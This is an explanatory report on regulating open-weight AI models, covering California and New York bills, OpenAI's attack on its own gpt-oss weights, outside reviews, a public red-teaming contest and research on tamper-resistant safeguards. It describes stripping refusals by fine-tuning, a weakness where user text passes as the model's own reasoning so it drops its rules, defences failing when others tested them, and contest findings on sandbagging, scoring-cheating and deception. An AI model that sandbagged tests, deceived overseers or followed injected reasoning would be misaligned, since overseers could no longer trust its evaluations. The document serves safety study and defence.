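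Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open software and models, made a more precise objection in a letter to Wiener. At the time, the bill required developers to identify specific tests that would be *sufficient* to provide reasonable assurance about a model and its derivatives. The organisations doubted that a developer acting in good faith could do this, especially for derivatives. They were right, because no finite set of tests can show that every possible modification is safe. Democrats on the US House Science Committee told the speaker of the California Assembly that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped".

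A week after the letter from Mozilla and its partners, the sponsors dropped the demand for sufficient tests. The final version required developers to take reasonable care to evaluate the risk through a testing procedure, but they no longer had to name specific tests before training. According to Brookings, opponents had overstated even the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance", which explicitly did not mean certainty. The bill never required anyone to prove that every possible use was safe.

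Supporters replied that a developer can test for foreseeable modifications without predicting every use. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2024) described the bill as a bare minimum against foreseeable risks. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could take the model back once it was public. Brookings notes that committed individuals could by then remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Before release, a developer can remove the safeguards from a copy of its own model and measure what that copy can do.

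Mozilla and its partners also compared open models to word processors, whose makers cannot stop a criminal from typing a ransom note. The comparison works for harms to which the tool contributes little. It is weak for the harms in the bill, because the worry is that a capable model would supply skills the attacker lacks, which a word processor does not do.

The supporters' reply did not solve the problem that open-weight developers had no safeguard that would reliably survive fine-tuning. If their tests found a dangerous ability, Understanding AI observed, the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights. *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's clause-by-clause reading, accepts this outcome on the grounds that a company should not release a model if doing so would negligently risk catastrophe.

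Whether that is right depends partly on the model's benefits. Understanding AI compared open models to trucks, which a few people have turned into bombs but which nobody would ban. An open model that helps one group attack computer networks might help many more people defend them. The guide maintains that reasonable care involves weighing costs against benefits, but Understanding AI doubted that a company could count on that argument in court and expected cautious lawyers to advise against publishing. No court decided the question because the bill was vetoed.

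### Newsom's veto

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill made no distinction based on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

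Newsom's veto message does not mention open weights, fine-tuning or derivatives, so the veto did not settle who is responsible for modified copies. His first objection would, if anything, support a wider law. His second, about the setting in which a model is used, fits open-weight models poorly because their developer cannot know where people will use them. A rule that depended on the setting would fall mostly on whoever deploys the model, and an attacker running the model at home would ignore the rule. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

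### Marginal risk and the cost of waiting

Many defenders of open models wanted governments to judge releases by marginal risk, using the method that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had published earlier in 2024. The argument is that restricting open weights immediately burdens researchers, small companies and people who build defences, so it is justified only if it prevents harm that would not happen anyway. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that open developers may be unable to meet obligations covering downstream use, even when developers of hosted models can.

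In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, applied this standard in a report on models with widely available weights. It recommended that the government not restrict such models for the time being, but monitor them and build the capacity to act. In the report's *Public Safety* chapter, the agency acknowledged that users could strip out safeguards, citing the $200 result on Llama 2, and that nobody could feasibly reverse a release. But it found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It added that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain.

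SB 1047 was closer to this standard than the debate suggested. It excluded harm from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere, and it held developers responsible only for harm they had caused or materially enabled. Its baseline was different, however, because information available only from other covered models did not qualify for the exclusion. A developer therefore could not claim the exclusion by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous release, which would have limited how much risk could build up over successive releases.

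The two approaches differed more over what to do when the evidence is missing. NTIA's approach lets release go ahead while the government looks for signs of danger, whereas SB 1047 would have required the developer to look first. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for "concrete harms" would almost certainly make regulation too late. This criticism is especially strong for open weights, because developers cannot undo a release if the model proves dangerous, although the evidence can inform the decision about the next model.

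Monitoring can provide earlier warning if it includes closed models, which tend to reach new abilities some months before open ones. A government that saw closed models begin to help novices with biological weapons would have some time to prepare before an open model could do the same. But this requires somebody to test the closed models well and report the results. The evidence has also changed since NTIA reviewed it. In the March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, leading models helped novices with biosecurity questions far more than an internet search did. Accurate answers are still a long way from a working weapon, but NTIA's finding of no added help is no longer a safe basis for policy.

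### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year after the veto, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators raised this figure from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opposition.

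Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outsiders took part in it. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must provide a more basic report on each model. All these developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

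These duties apply to open-weight models too, because the law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it. But SB 53 does not prohibit a dangerous release, and it leaves the choice of tests to the developer. A company has to test versions with the safeguards removed only if its framework promises to. The framework must also cover security, but only for unreleased weights, as in the 2023 White House commitments.

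New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The amended law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As of early December 2026, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

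Neither law requires a developer to test modified copies before publishing a model's weights. They also lack an equivalent of SB 1047's $10 million rule for deciding when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible. The European Union's AI Act uses its own threshold to decide this.

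## OpenAI's gpt-oss: attacking one's own model before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone modify them and sell the result. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous they could make it. SB 1047 would have required tests of modified copies, but not for a model this small. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at top speed, the chips would have performed less than a fifth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in that time.

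OpenAI calls this kind of test malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to the usual practice of measuring how often the released model refuses, because a determined attacker will not use the model as released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document that came with the weights, repeats an earlier company position that tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

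### What OpenAI wanted to know

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each category has a level called High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model.

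The unmodified gpt-oss-120b scored below High on standard tests in all three categories. OpenAI then examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High in the biological and chemical category or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. It concluded that the answer to both questions was no.

A developer needs both answers because one doesn't determine the other. A model below High could still be the most dangerous one that anybody can download, and a model that reaches High could add little risk if an equally capable one is already public.

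The researchers did not attack the model in the self-improvement category. They judged it far from High there and thought a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to change that. In the biological and chemical category, all the published tests are about biology, so little direct evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion that the model fell short of High for chemical weapons.

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, objected to the choice of biology and cybersecurity on broader grounds. Weedon, who has led safety and red-teaming work at technology companies, thought the choice reflected a national security outlook common among AI labs, and argued that hypothetical catastrophes should not keep overshadowing harms already happening. OpenAI did test for hate speech, sexual content and advice on crime, but only on the models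 as released. In those tests gpt-oss-120b gave a safe answer to about 98% or more of prompts that used a known trick to get past refusals, but that figure no longer applies once someone downloads the model and removes the refusals.

A developer could reasonably spend a limited testing budget first on the harms where one success could kill many people. But OpenAI's two answers cover only biology and hacking.

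### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. Both attackers Zhang profiles, the radicalised researcher and the small criminal group, are much poorer.

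OpenAI also gave its hypothetical attacker resources that are hard to buy, including the company's own training software and people who know how to use it. This is about as close as an open-weight developer can get to a builder's overload test. However, OpenAI assumed the attacker would only adjust the finished model, without repeating any of its main training.

OpenAI began by training the model further to remove its refusals. The resulting model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI did not consider this the hard part, since outsiders had done the same to many open models.

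The researchers then made two versions of the model. They trained one to use a web browser and gave it specialist biology material, with extra material on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model lagged furthest behind human experts. They trained the other on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve hidden text. They held back the professional-level exercises for the final test and blocked websites containing solutions.

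For comparison, OpenAI used o3, one of its strongest closed models, and three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). In the biology tests, OpenAI also ran o3 without its refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by tricking it. OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models.

Wallace and colleagues ran the whole experiment on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, which they describe as similar in ability to the version OpenAI published. They did not publish the attacked models, and they described the training only in outline to avoid helping real attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

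### What the attack achieved

OpenAI's four main internal biology tests differ in how close they come to laboratory work. In the long-form test, the model writes answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions on knowledge people usually gain only by working in the field. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find a serious error in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but uses 52 unpublished procedures that PhD scientists wrote from their own experience.

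Wallace and colleagues show most of the models' scores only as bar charts. The table uses the scores transcribed in Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a summary of their paper, and the expert scores that OpenAI reported. All figures are percentages.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | After malicious fine-tuning | Best of the three Chinese models | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
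|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | About 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 42 (median), 54 (consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The table's order for tacit knowledge is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues write that the attacked gpt-oss beat o3 by a point, but the model card, like the table, puts o3 first. The scores are so close that the order hardly matters.

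The unmodified model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. Removing the refusals alone raised its score to 62.5, compared with 20 for the experts, which shows that a refusal rate is a poor measure of what a model knows. Web browsing then added about eight points on tacit knowledge. Specialist biology training, on top of both changes, added between 0.3 and 4.6 points depending on the test.

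Those last gains are small. Perhaps gpt-oss already had nearly all the ability that this sort of training could bring out, in which case a real attacker would do little better. But OpenAI's attack may also have been too weak. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data were fairly small and had gaps, that they gave the model simple tools, and that they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the main training. An attacker who addressed these limits might get further.

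OpenAI removed roughly half of several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not gain much quickly by restoring the missing data, which would also mean that removing it had provided little protection.

The cybersecurity attack achieved less. On the professional exercises, the attacked model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the unmodified gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also asked the models to carry out an entire attack on each of five simulated computer networks, and no model, including o3, completed one without help.

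Removing refusals could not improve gpt-oss's results on these exercises, because the model had never refused them. Browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security knowledge. It misjudged time limits, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches too early. Better software around the model can compensate for some of these failures, and an attacker can add it years after the release.

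An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. To estimate the effect of more attempts, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. A lower α means that each new attempt adds less because it tends to repeat earlier mistakes. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when privately searching public code for flaws, but that one trying to stay hidden in a live network probably could not. The score after 12 attempts is therefore a better guide to the danger of a network intrusion than to the danger of a long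 search for flaws in code.

### "Below o3, which is below High"

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either category, even after the attack. For biology, the model card gives two reasons: the model fell short on the complex laboratory troubleshooting tests, and it handles only text, which limits its use in work that depends on images. Wallace and colleagues describe the overall judgement as a "holistic process" that also weighs possible attackers and available safeguards.

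Much of the public argument for the release, however, comes down to a short chain:

attacked gpt-oss < o3 < High

The evidence supports reasonably well the claim that the modified gpt-oss is less capable than o3 in biology, at least for the attack that OpenAI carried out. In the company's own biology tests, gpt-oss scored below o3 on average, and clearly below it on laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests and found the two models about level. After longer exercises and manual red-teaming, it judged o3 more reliable and more thorough. But the score for gpt-oss is only a lower bound on what modification could achieve, so a better attack might close the gap.

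The right-hand comparison depends on OpenAI's own classification of o3, which was a close call. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and one of the outside reviewers of the gpt-oss experiments, points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Much like o3, the attacked gpt-oss does better than experts at answering biology questions and worse at working out why an experiment failed.

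The verdict that gpt-oss was below High depends heavily on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The evidence from ProtocolQA is fairly solid. The model scored 28%, well below the median expert's 42%, and with 108 questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions is up to about 8.5 points either way. The evidence from TroubleshootingBench is weaker. It has only 52 questions, so the margin could be as much as 12 points, more than the 10.7-point gap between the model's score and the expert score. The gap is more certain than this suggests because the experts answered the same questions, but 52 questions still provide little evidence for an irreversible decision.

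The tests also don't match the definition of High, which concerns how much a model helps novices. None of the tests OpenAI reported had novices work with the model. A human uplift trial would have measured that help directly. OpenAI's baselines are scientists with doctorates, but a model that troubleshoots worse than an expert could still greatly help someone who cannot troubleshoot at all. A model can also do well on written questions without bringing a novice any closer to growing anything in a dish. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would find hardest.

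A level of ability that was acceptable in o3, which OpenAI hosted, may not be acceptable in a model anyone can download. Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for the downloadable model. OpenAI kept its definition of High for gpt-oss but gave more weight to the comparison with existing models than it had in earlier releases.

By the time it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted system released in July 2025, as High in biology. The company therefore classed its best hosted system above the High threshold and its new open model below it, with o3 in between.

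The exercise still produced far better evidence about severe misuse than Meta had offered for Llama 2. A well-equipped team tried to turn gpt-oss into a dangerous biology assistant and could not bring it up to o3's level at laboratory troubleshooting.

### Comparison with the open models of summer 2025

At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found that the attacked version of gpt-oss was generally better at biology than DeepSeek's model, and scored 3 to 5 points higher on the automated tests even when the DeepSeek model could browse the web. On that evidence, releasing gpt-oss would have somewhat increased the biology capabilities available in open-weight models.

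Partway through the testing, the developers of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 published their weights. OpenAI added both models to the comparison, found them competitive with the attacked version of gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell because two other companies had released their models, although gpt-oss itself had not changed. Casper and colleagues found nothing in developers' documentation to show that either company had examined the same questions before release.

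Wallace and colleagues recognise that small steps like this can add up, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's first question addresses absolute risk, and without it the comparison with Qwen and Kimi would have been a weak reason to release the model.

The comparison was also uneven. In most of OpenAI's tests, the attacked gpt-oss had extra training and a web browser, while the Chinese models had neither. Equal treatment would probably have raised the Chinese models' scores and made gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison, so the imbalance strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. But it also left unknown how dangerous the existing open models could become under the same attack.

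The fairest comparison in the table is between the unmodified models, all without browsing. This excludes the long-form questions, which gpt-oss refused. Kimi K2 beat gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, but gpt-oss was ahead on both laboratory tests, with 26.5 against 23.8 on ProtocolQA and 23.0 against 18.4 on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues found the TroubleshootingBench lead statistically significant. These two skills also kept o3 and gpt-oss below High. If troubleshooting is what holds attackers back, gpt-oss added most in the skill that matters most, and an overall statement that other open models score "at or near" it obscures this.

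The lead is a few points on tests that every model failed by expert standards, so it hardly overturns OpenAI's conclusion. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release may add a small amount of biological capability. They say in the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" is limited. That conclusion goes a step beyond the test scores they measured.

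The comparison also reflects the models available in summer 2025. If open models lag in biology by the 3 to 12 months given in the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, one would have matched ChatGPT agent by about July 2026 at the latest. The Next Web went further in a 2026 headline: *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

As stronger open models appear, gpt-oss becomes a less attractive choice for an attacker, so its marginal risk probably shrinks, though better attack methods may still increase what its weights can do. The 2025 results don't apply to new models, so developers have to run the attack again for each one. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need safeguards that resist fine-tuning, along with a society better prepared for biological and cyber threats.

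### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) to criticise its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and published an account of its part in the review in October 2025.

METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini. The draft's preliminary results were also for o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the attack on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' comments into account. This order let METR influence the experiments while they could still be changed, but it also meant that METR's recommendations addressed the plan and the o4-mini trial run rather than the gpt-oss-120b results. METR checked the published results after the weights were released.

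OpenAI kept METR's assignment narrow. It wanted suggestions for additional tests or for ways to draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities. The suggestions had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's staff had to be able to carry them out within 14 working days using data they could obtain. A human uplift trial would hardly have fit within those limits. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities, whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or whether OpenAI had sound reasons for where it set the High threshold.

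OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version without paying for the retraining. This seems more likely to lead to a dangerous copy than a terrorist group acquiring millions of dollars' worth of computing, and OpenAI's test did not cover it.

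METR marked six of its recommendations as highly urgent and considers five of them implemented:

- OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' ability, and reran all the models on it.
- It added training material that resembled ProtocolQA more closely.
- It showed how scores changed when the model had more attempts or computing time.
- It spelled out the assumed attacker's skills, data and budget.
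- It reported results in a way that separated refusals from inability.

By METR's count, OpenAI acted on eight of the 17 recommendations: five of the seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of the six on additional tests, one of the three requests for information, and not the one on safeguards. METR reports that OpenAI's own count was nine. On either count, OpenAI was more willing to strengthen its attack than to widen the range of tests.

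OpenAI turned down three recommendations that reviewers had called urgent. It declined to use stronger supporting software in every test because, it said, its partial trials had suggested little gain. It also saw little point in calculating how much an open model could help with questions that closed models refuse, since closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions used in testing. The third recommendation, which it also rejected, was to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test reflects real troubleshooting imperfectly.

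The ProtocolQA proposal mattered because, of the four biology tests METR had counted, ProtocolQA was the only one on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Had OpenAI dropped it without a replacement, o3 would have beaten the experts on every remaining test, and the claim that o3 was below High would have been much harder to defend. OpenAI kept it because it measured the ability to detect errors, which the other tests did not. That reason is sensible, but OpenAI had a stake in the decision, because its case depended on ProtocolQA more than on any other test. To OpenAI's credit, the new TroubleshootingBench tests a similar skill with material that is not available online, and o3 fell short of the experts there too.

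METR's sixth urgent request was that OpenAI give clear criteria, with reasons, for calling a model High. METR considers this request only partly met. The public can see some of the individual benchmarks, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but not how many of them a model would have to pass, or by how much. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

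Registering a threshold is meant to let others check later whether anybody moved it, which they can't do if the threshold is secret. METR suggests a workable compromise for a developer that keeps adding new tests. The developer would update its thresholds regularly, but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests they apply to.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the approval process did not alter its conclusions. It did make one substantive cut at the request of OpenAI, which regards its drafts as confidential. The cut removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper in its discussion of the thresholds. Readers therefore cannot tell how the two versions differed on the most contested part of the decision.

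OpenAI designed the test, chose the threshold, judged the result and stood to gain from the release. The reviewers improved the attack and gave outsiders a much clearer view of its limits, but none of them had the authority to block the release.

### The $500,000 contest

On the day it published the weights, OpenAI opened a public red-teaming contest with $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the contest was for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, which runs on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had run its own attack on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

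The contest asked for previously unreported flaws. According to Weedon, OpenAI was interested in models that cheat on the way a task is scored, deceive people about their aims, misuse tools or leak data. It also wanted cases of sandbagging, where a model performs worse than it can, especially when a test seems to be under way, and ways of manipulating the written reasoning a model produces before answering. These flaws mostly concern how the model behaves as released, and have little to do with how much a copy without refusals could help somebody build a weapon.

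MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 5,900 people took part in the challenge and submitted over 600 entries. MCML, a Munich research centre, had a team in the top 20 that found general weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model reasoning about whether to comply. Holistic AI (2025), a company that won $50,000 together with University College London, tested the model both on its own and as an agent that carries out tasks with tools. Its press release describes vulnerabilities that only the agent tests exposed.

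*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a blog post by the participant ndurner, highlights another entry, by Charles Ye and a teammate. They found that the model could treat text from a user as its own reasoning about the rules, and then stop following them. They supported this with evidence from the model's internal activity. The weakness also affected o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

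OpenAI had some warning of trouble in this area. The model card reports a test in which a user tries to make the model break an instruction from the company running it. The 20b model resisted 64% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. The contest added an explanation and the discovery that a closed model had the same problem.

*Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports that the judges gave ndurner's entry on sandbagging an honourable mention. If the model in OpenAI's own experiments performed worse when it recognised a test, every ability score in the table would be too low. The entry concerned the smaller model and does not establish that the 120b version sandbagged in the biology tests, but it is one more reason to treat those scores as minimum values.

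After Ye's team found the weakness, OpenAI could correct it for every o4-mini user at once. For gpt-oss-20b, it could only publish a new version or advise people to add their own filters, and anyone who preferred the flawed version could keep it.

Weedon welcomed the contest but wanted OpenAI to explain which findings it would act on and why. Without that, she wrote, it is hard to tell real safety work from "accountability theater". OpenAI ran the contest after releasing the weights, which made the question more pressing. If OpenAI had run it a few months earlier on a hosted copy of the model, it could have trained against the best entries before release. It would have missed some of the findings, because work like that of Ye's team, which looks inside the model, requires the weights or something close to them. But OpenAI could have given selected teams such access under contract, as it gave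 SecureBio access to the attacked model.

An earlier contest would have made gpt-oss sturdier for the companies and individuals who use it unmodified. But, like Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2, it would not have prevented anyone from training the model to stop refusing.

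## Experiments on safeguards meant to survive modification

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the finding that even an attacked copy fell short of the company's danger threshold, not on any safeguard outlasting retraining. If the developer of a stronger model finds that its own attack produces something dangerous, it can withhold the weights or try to build in a safeguard that is impractical for attackers to remove. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard inside the weights survives attempts to train it away.

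Researchers have tried two main approaches. Some take a finished model, which may already contain dangerous knowledge, and train it further so that an attacker's retraining has little effect. Others remove hazardous material from the original training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has to teach it from scratch. Developers can apply the first approach to an existing model, but filtering has to be planned before training starts. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter didn't work.

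### The gap between shipped and stripped models

How much a safeguard has to hold back depends on what the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this for ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The team works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and published its software so that developers could run the same comparison on their own models. For each model it calculated:

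effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous knowledge × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The accuracy figure comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a public test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance figure comes from a separate set of openly dangerous requests. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a copy without safeguards and the released model.

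Most of the Llama models as shipped complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons, although the 70B version complied considerably more often. Copies without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Fine-tuning on 51 examples was enough to remove the refusals and hardly changed what the models knew. With or without safeguards, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1B model to about 85% for the 405B model. Effective dangerous capability is compliance multiplied by accuracy, so at 95% compliance the 1B model would score 0.52 and the 405B model 0.81. Most of the shipped models scored below 0.05, whatever their size.

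The gap therefore widens mainly because larger models contain more knowledge. A developer that tested its models only as shipped would see almost no change between sizes, even though the danger in the weights grew with size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

Removing the refusals sometimes damaged the models. On harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned copies typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though larger models lost less. A second removal method, which needs no training, left the quality of the answers almost unchanged.

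Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their product is a proxy. A model that does well on harmless questions about virology may do worse on dangerous ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. They also tested only models with ordinary safety training, so their results don't show how large the gap would be for a model whose developer had tried to make the safeguards last.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

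Two defences from 2024 seemed to last much longer than ordinary refusal training. RepNoise, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. Its developers reported that a small Llama 2 chat model with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR first disrupts a model's knowledge of weapons in a similar way, then trains the model against simulated attacks. Its developers tried 28 attacks, mostly variations on fine-tuning, and reported that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps. A step is one update of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to prove robust under this kind of red-teaming.

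Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google (2024) then re-tested both defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They attacked the released RepNoise model with its developers' own code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the attacker's training examples, which the original code fed to the model in a fixed order. They ran the attack five times, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the shuffle. Changing the seed was enough to make RepNoise fail, and the same was true of TAR.

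Other small changes altered the results considerably. Qi and colleagues ran the same attack with different software, adjusted its settings slightly and changed the format of the test questions. In most of the experiments, they stayed within the limits of what each defence's developers had said it was meant to withstand.

Random variation matters a great deal because a real attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. Suppose a defence withstands 80% of attempts, each independent. An attacker who tries five times has a probability of 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, of succeeding at least once. A developer that runs the attack once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold, and even a reassuring average over many runs can include one in which the defence fails completely.

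Other defences have a similar record. Their developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But when Casper and colleagues, including several from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed the field, the best independent result they knew of for defences added after the main training was resistance to several hundred steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

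Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured that damage directly in *TAMPERTEST*. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Each model's score was its error rate on hazardous biology questions multiplied by its accuracy on general tests, so a good score required both to be high. TAR scored lowest because its general ability collapsed, although it kept failing the hazardous questions as intended.

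Their ranking also has a weakness, because a model that never knew much biology can score well without resisting modification. Two ordinary models with no special defence took the top places. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, against 0.316 for a similar model without the defence. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to mean much.

The developers of these defences concentrated on attackers who retrain the model, and a further result from 2026 suggests that in many cases this focus was too narrow. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* describes two simple attacks that involve no training and need very little computing power. Against defences designed to survive fine-tuning, the attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

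### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

Defences added after training have to suppress knowledge that is still in the weights. Qi and colleagues found that even methods meant to make a model "unlearn" information often left it easy to recover. If the model never learned the information, an attacker has to supply it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming for them to know little weapons-relevant biology but be otherwise normal.

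O'Brien and colleagues had another language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on such subjects, then used those terms to find material to remove. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% of those in a final stage, which had more instructional and specialist text. Their weaker filter treated the main data the same way, but in the final stage it passed the suspect documents to a small classifier, which judged their content and removed only 4.96% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. Both filters removed a good deal of harmless science, because the researchers preferred that to letting hazardous documents through.

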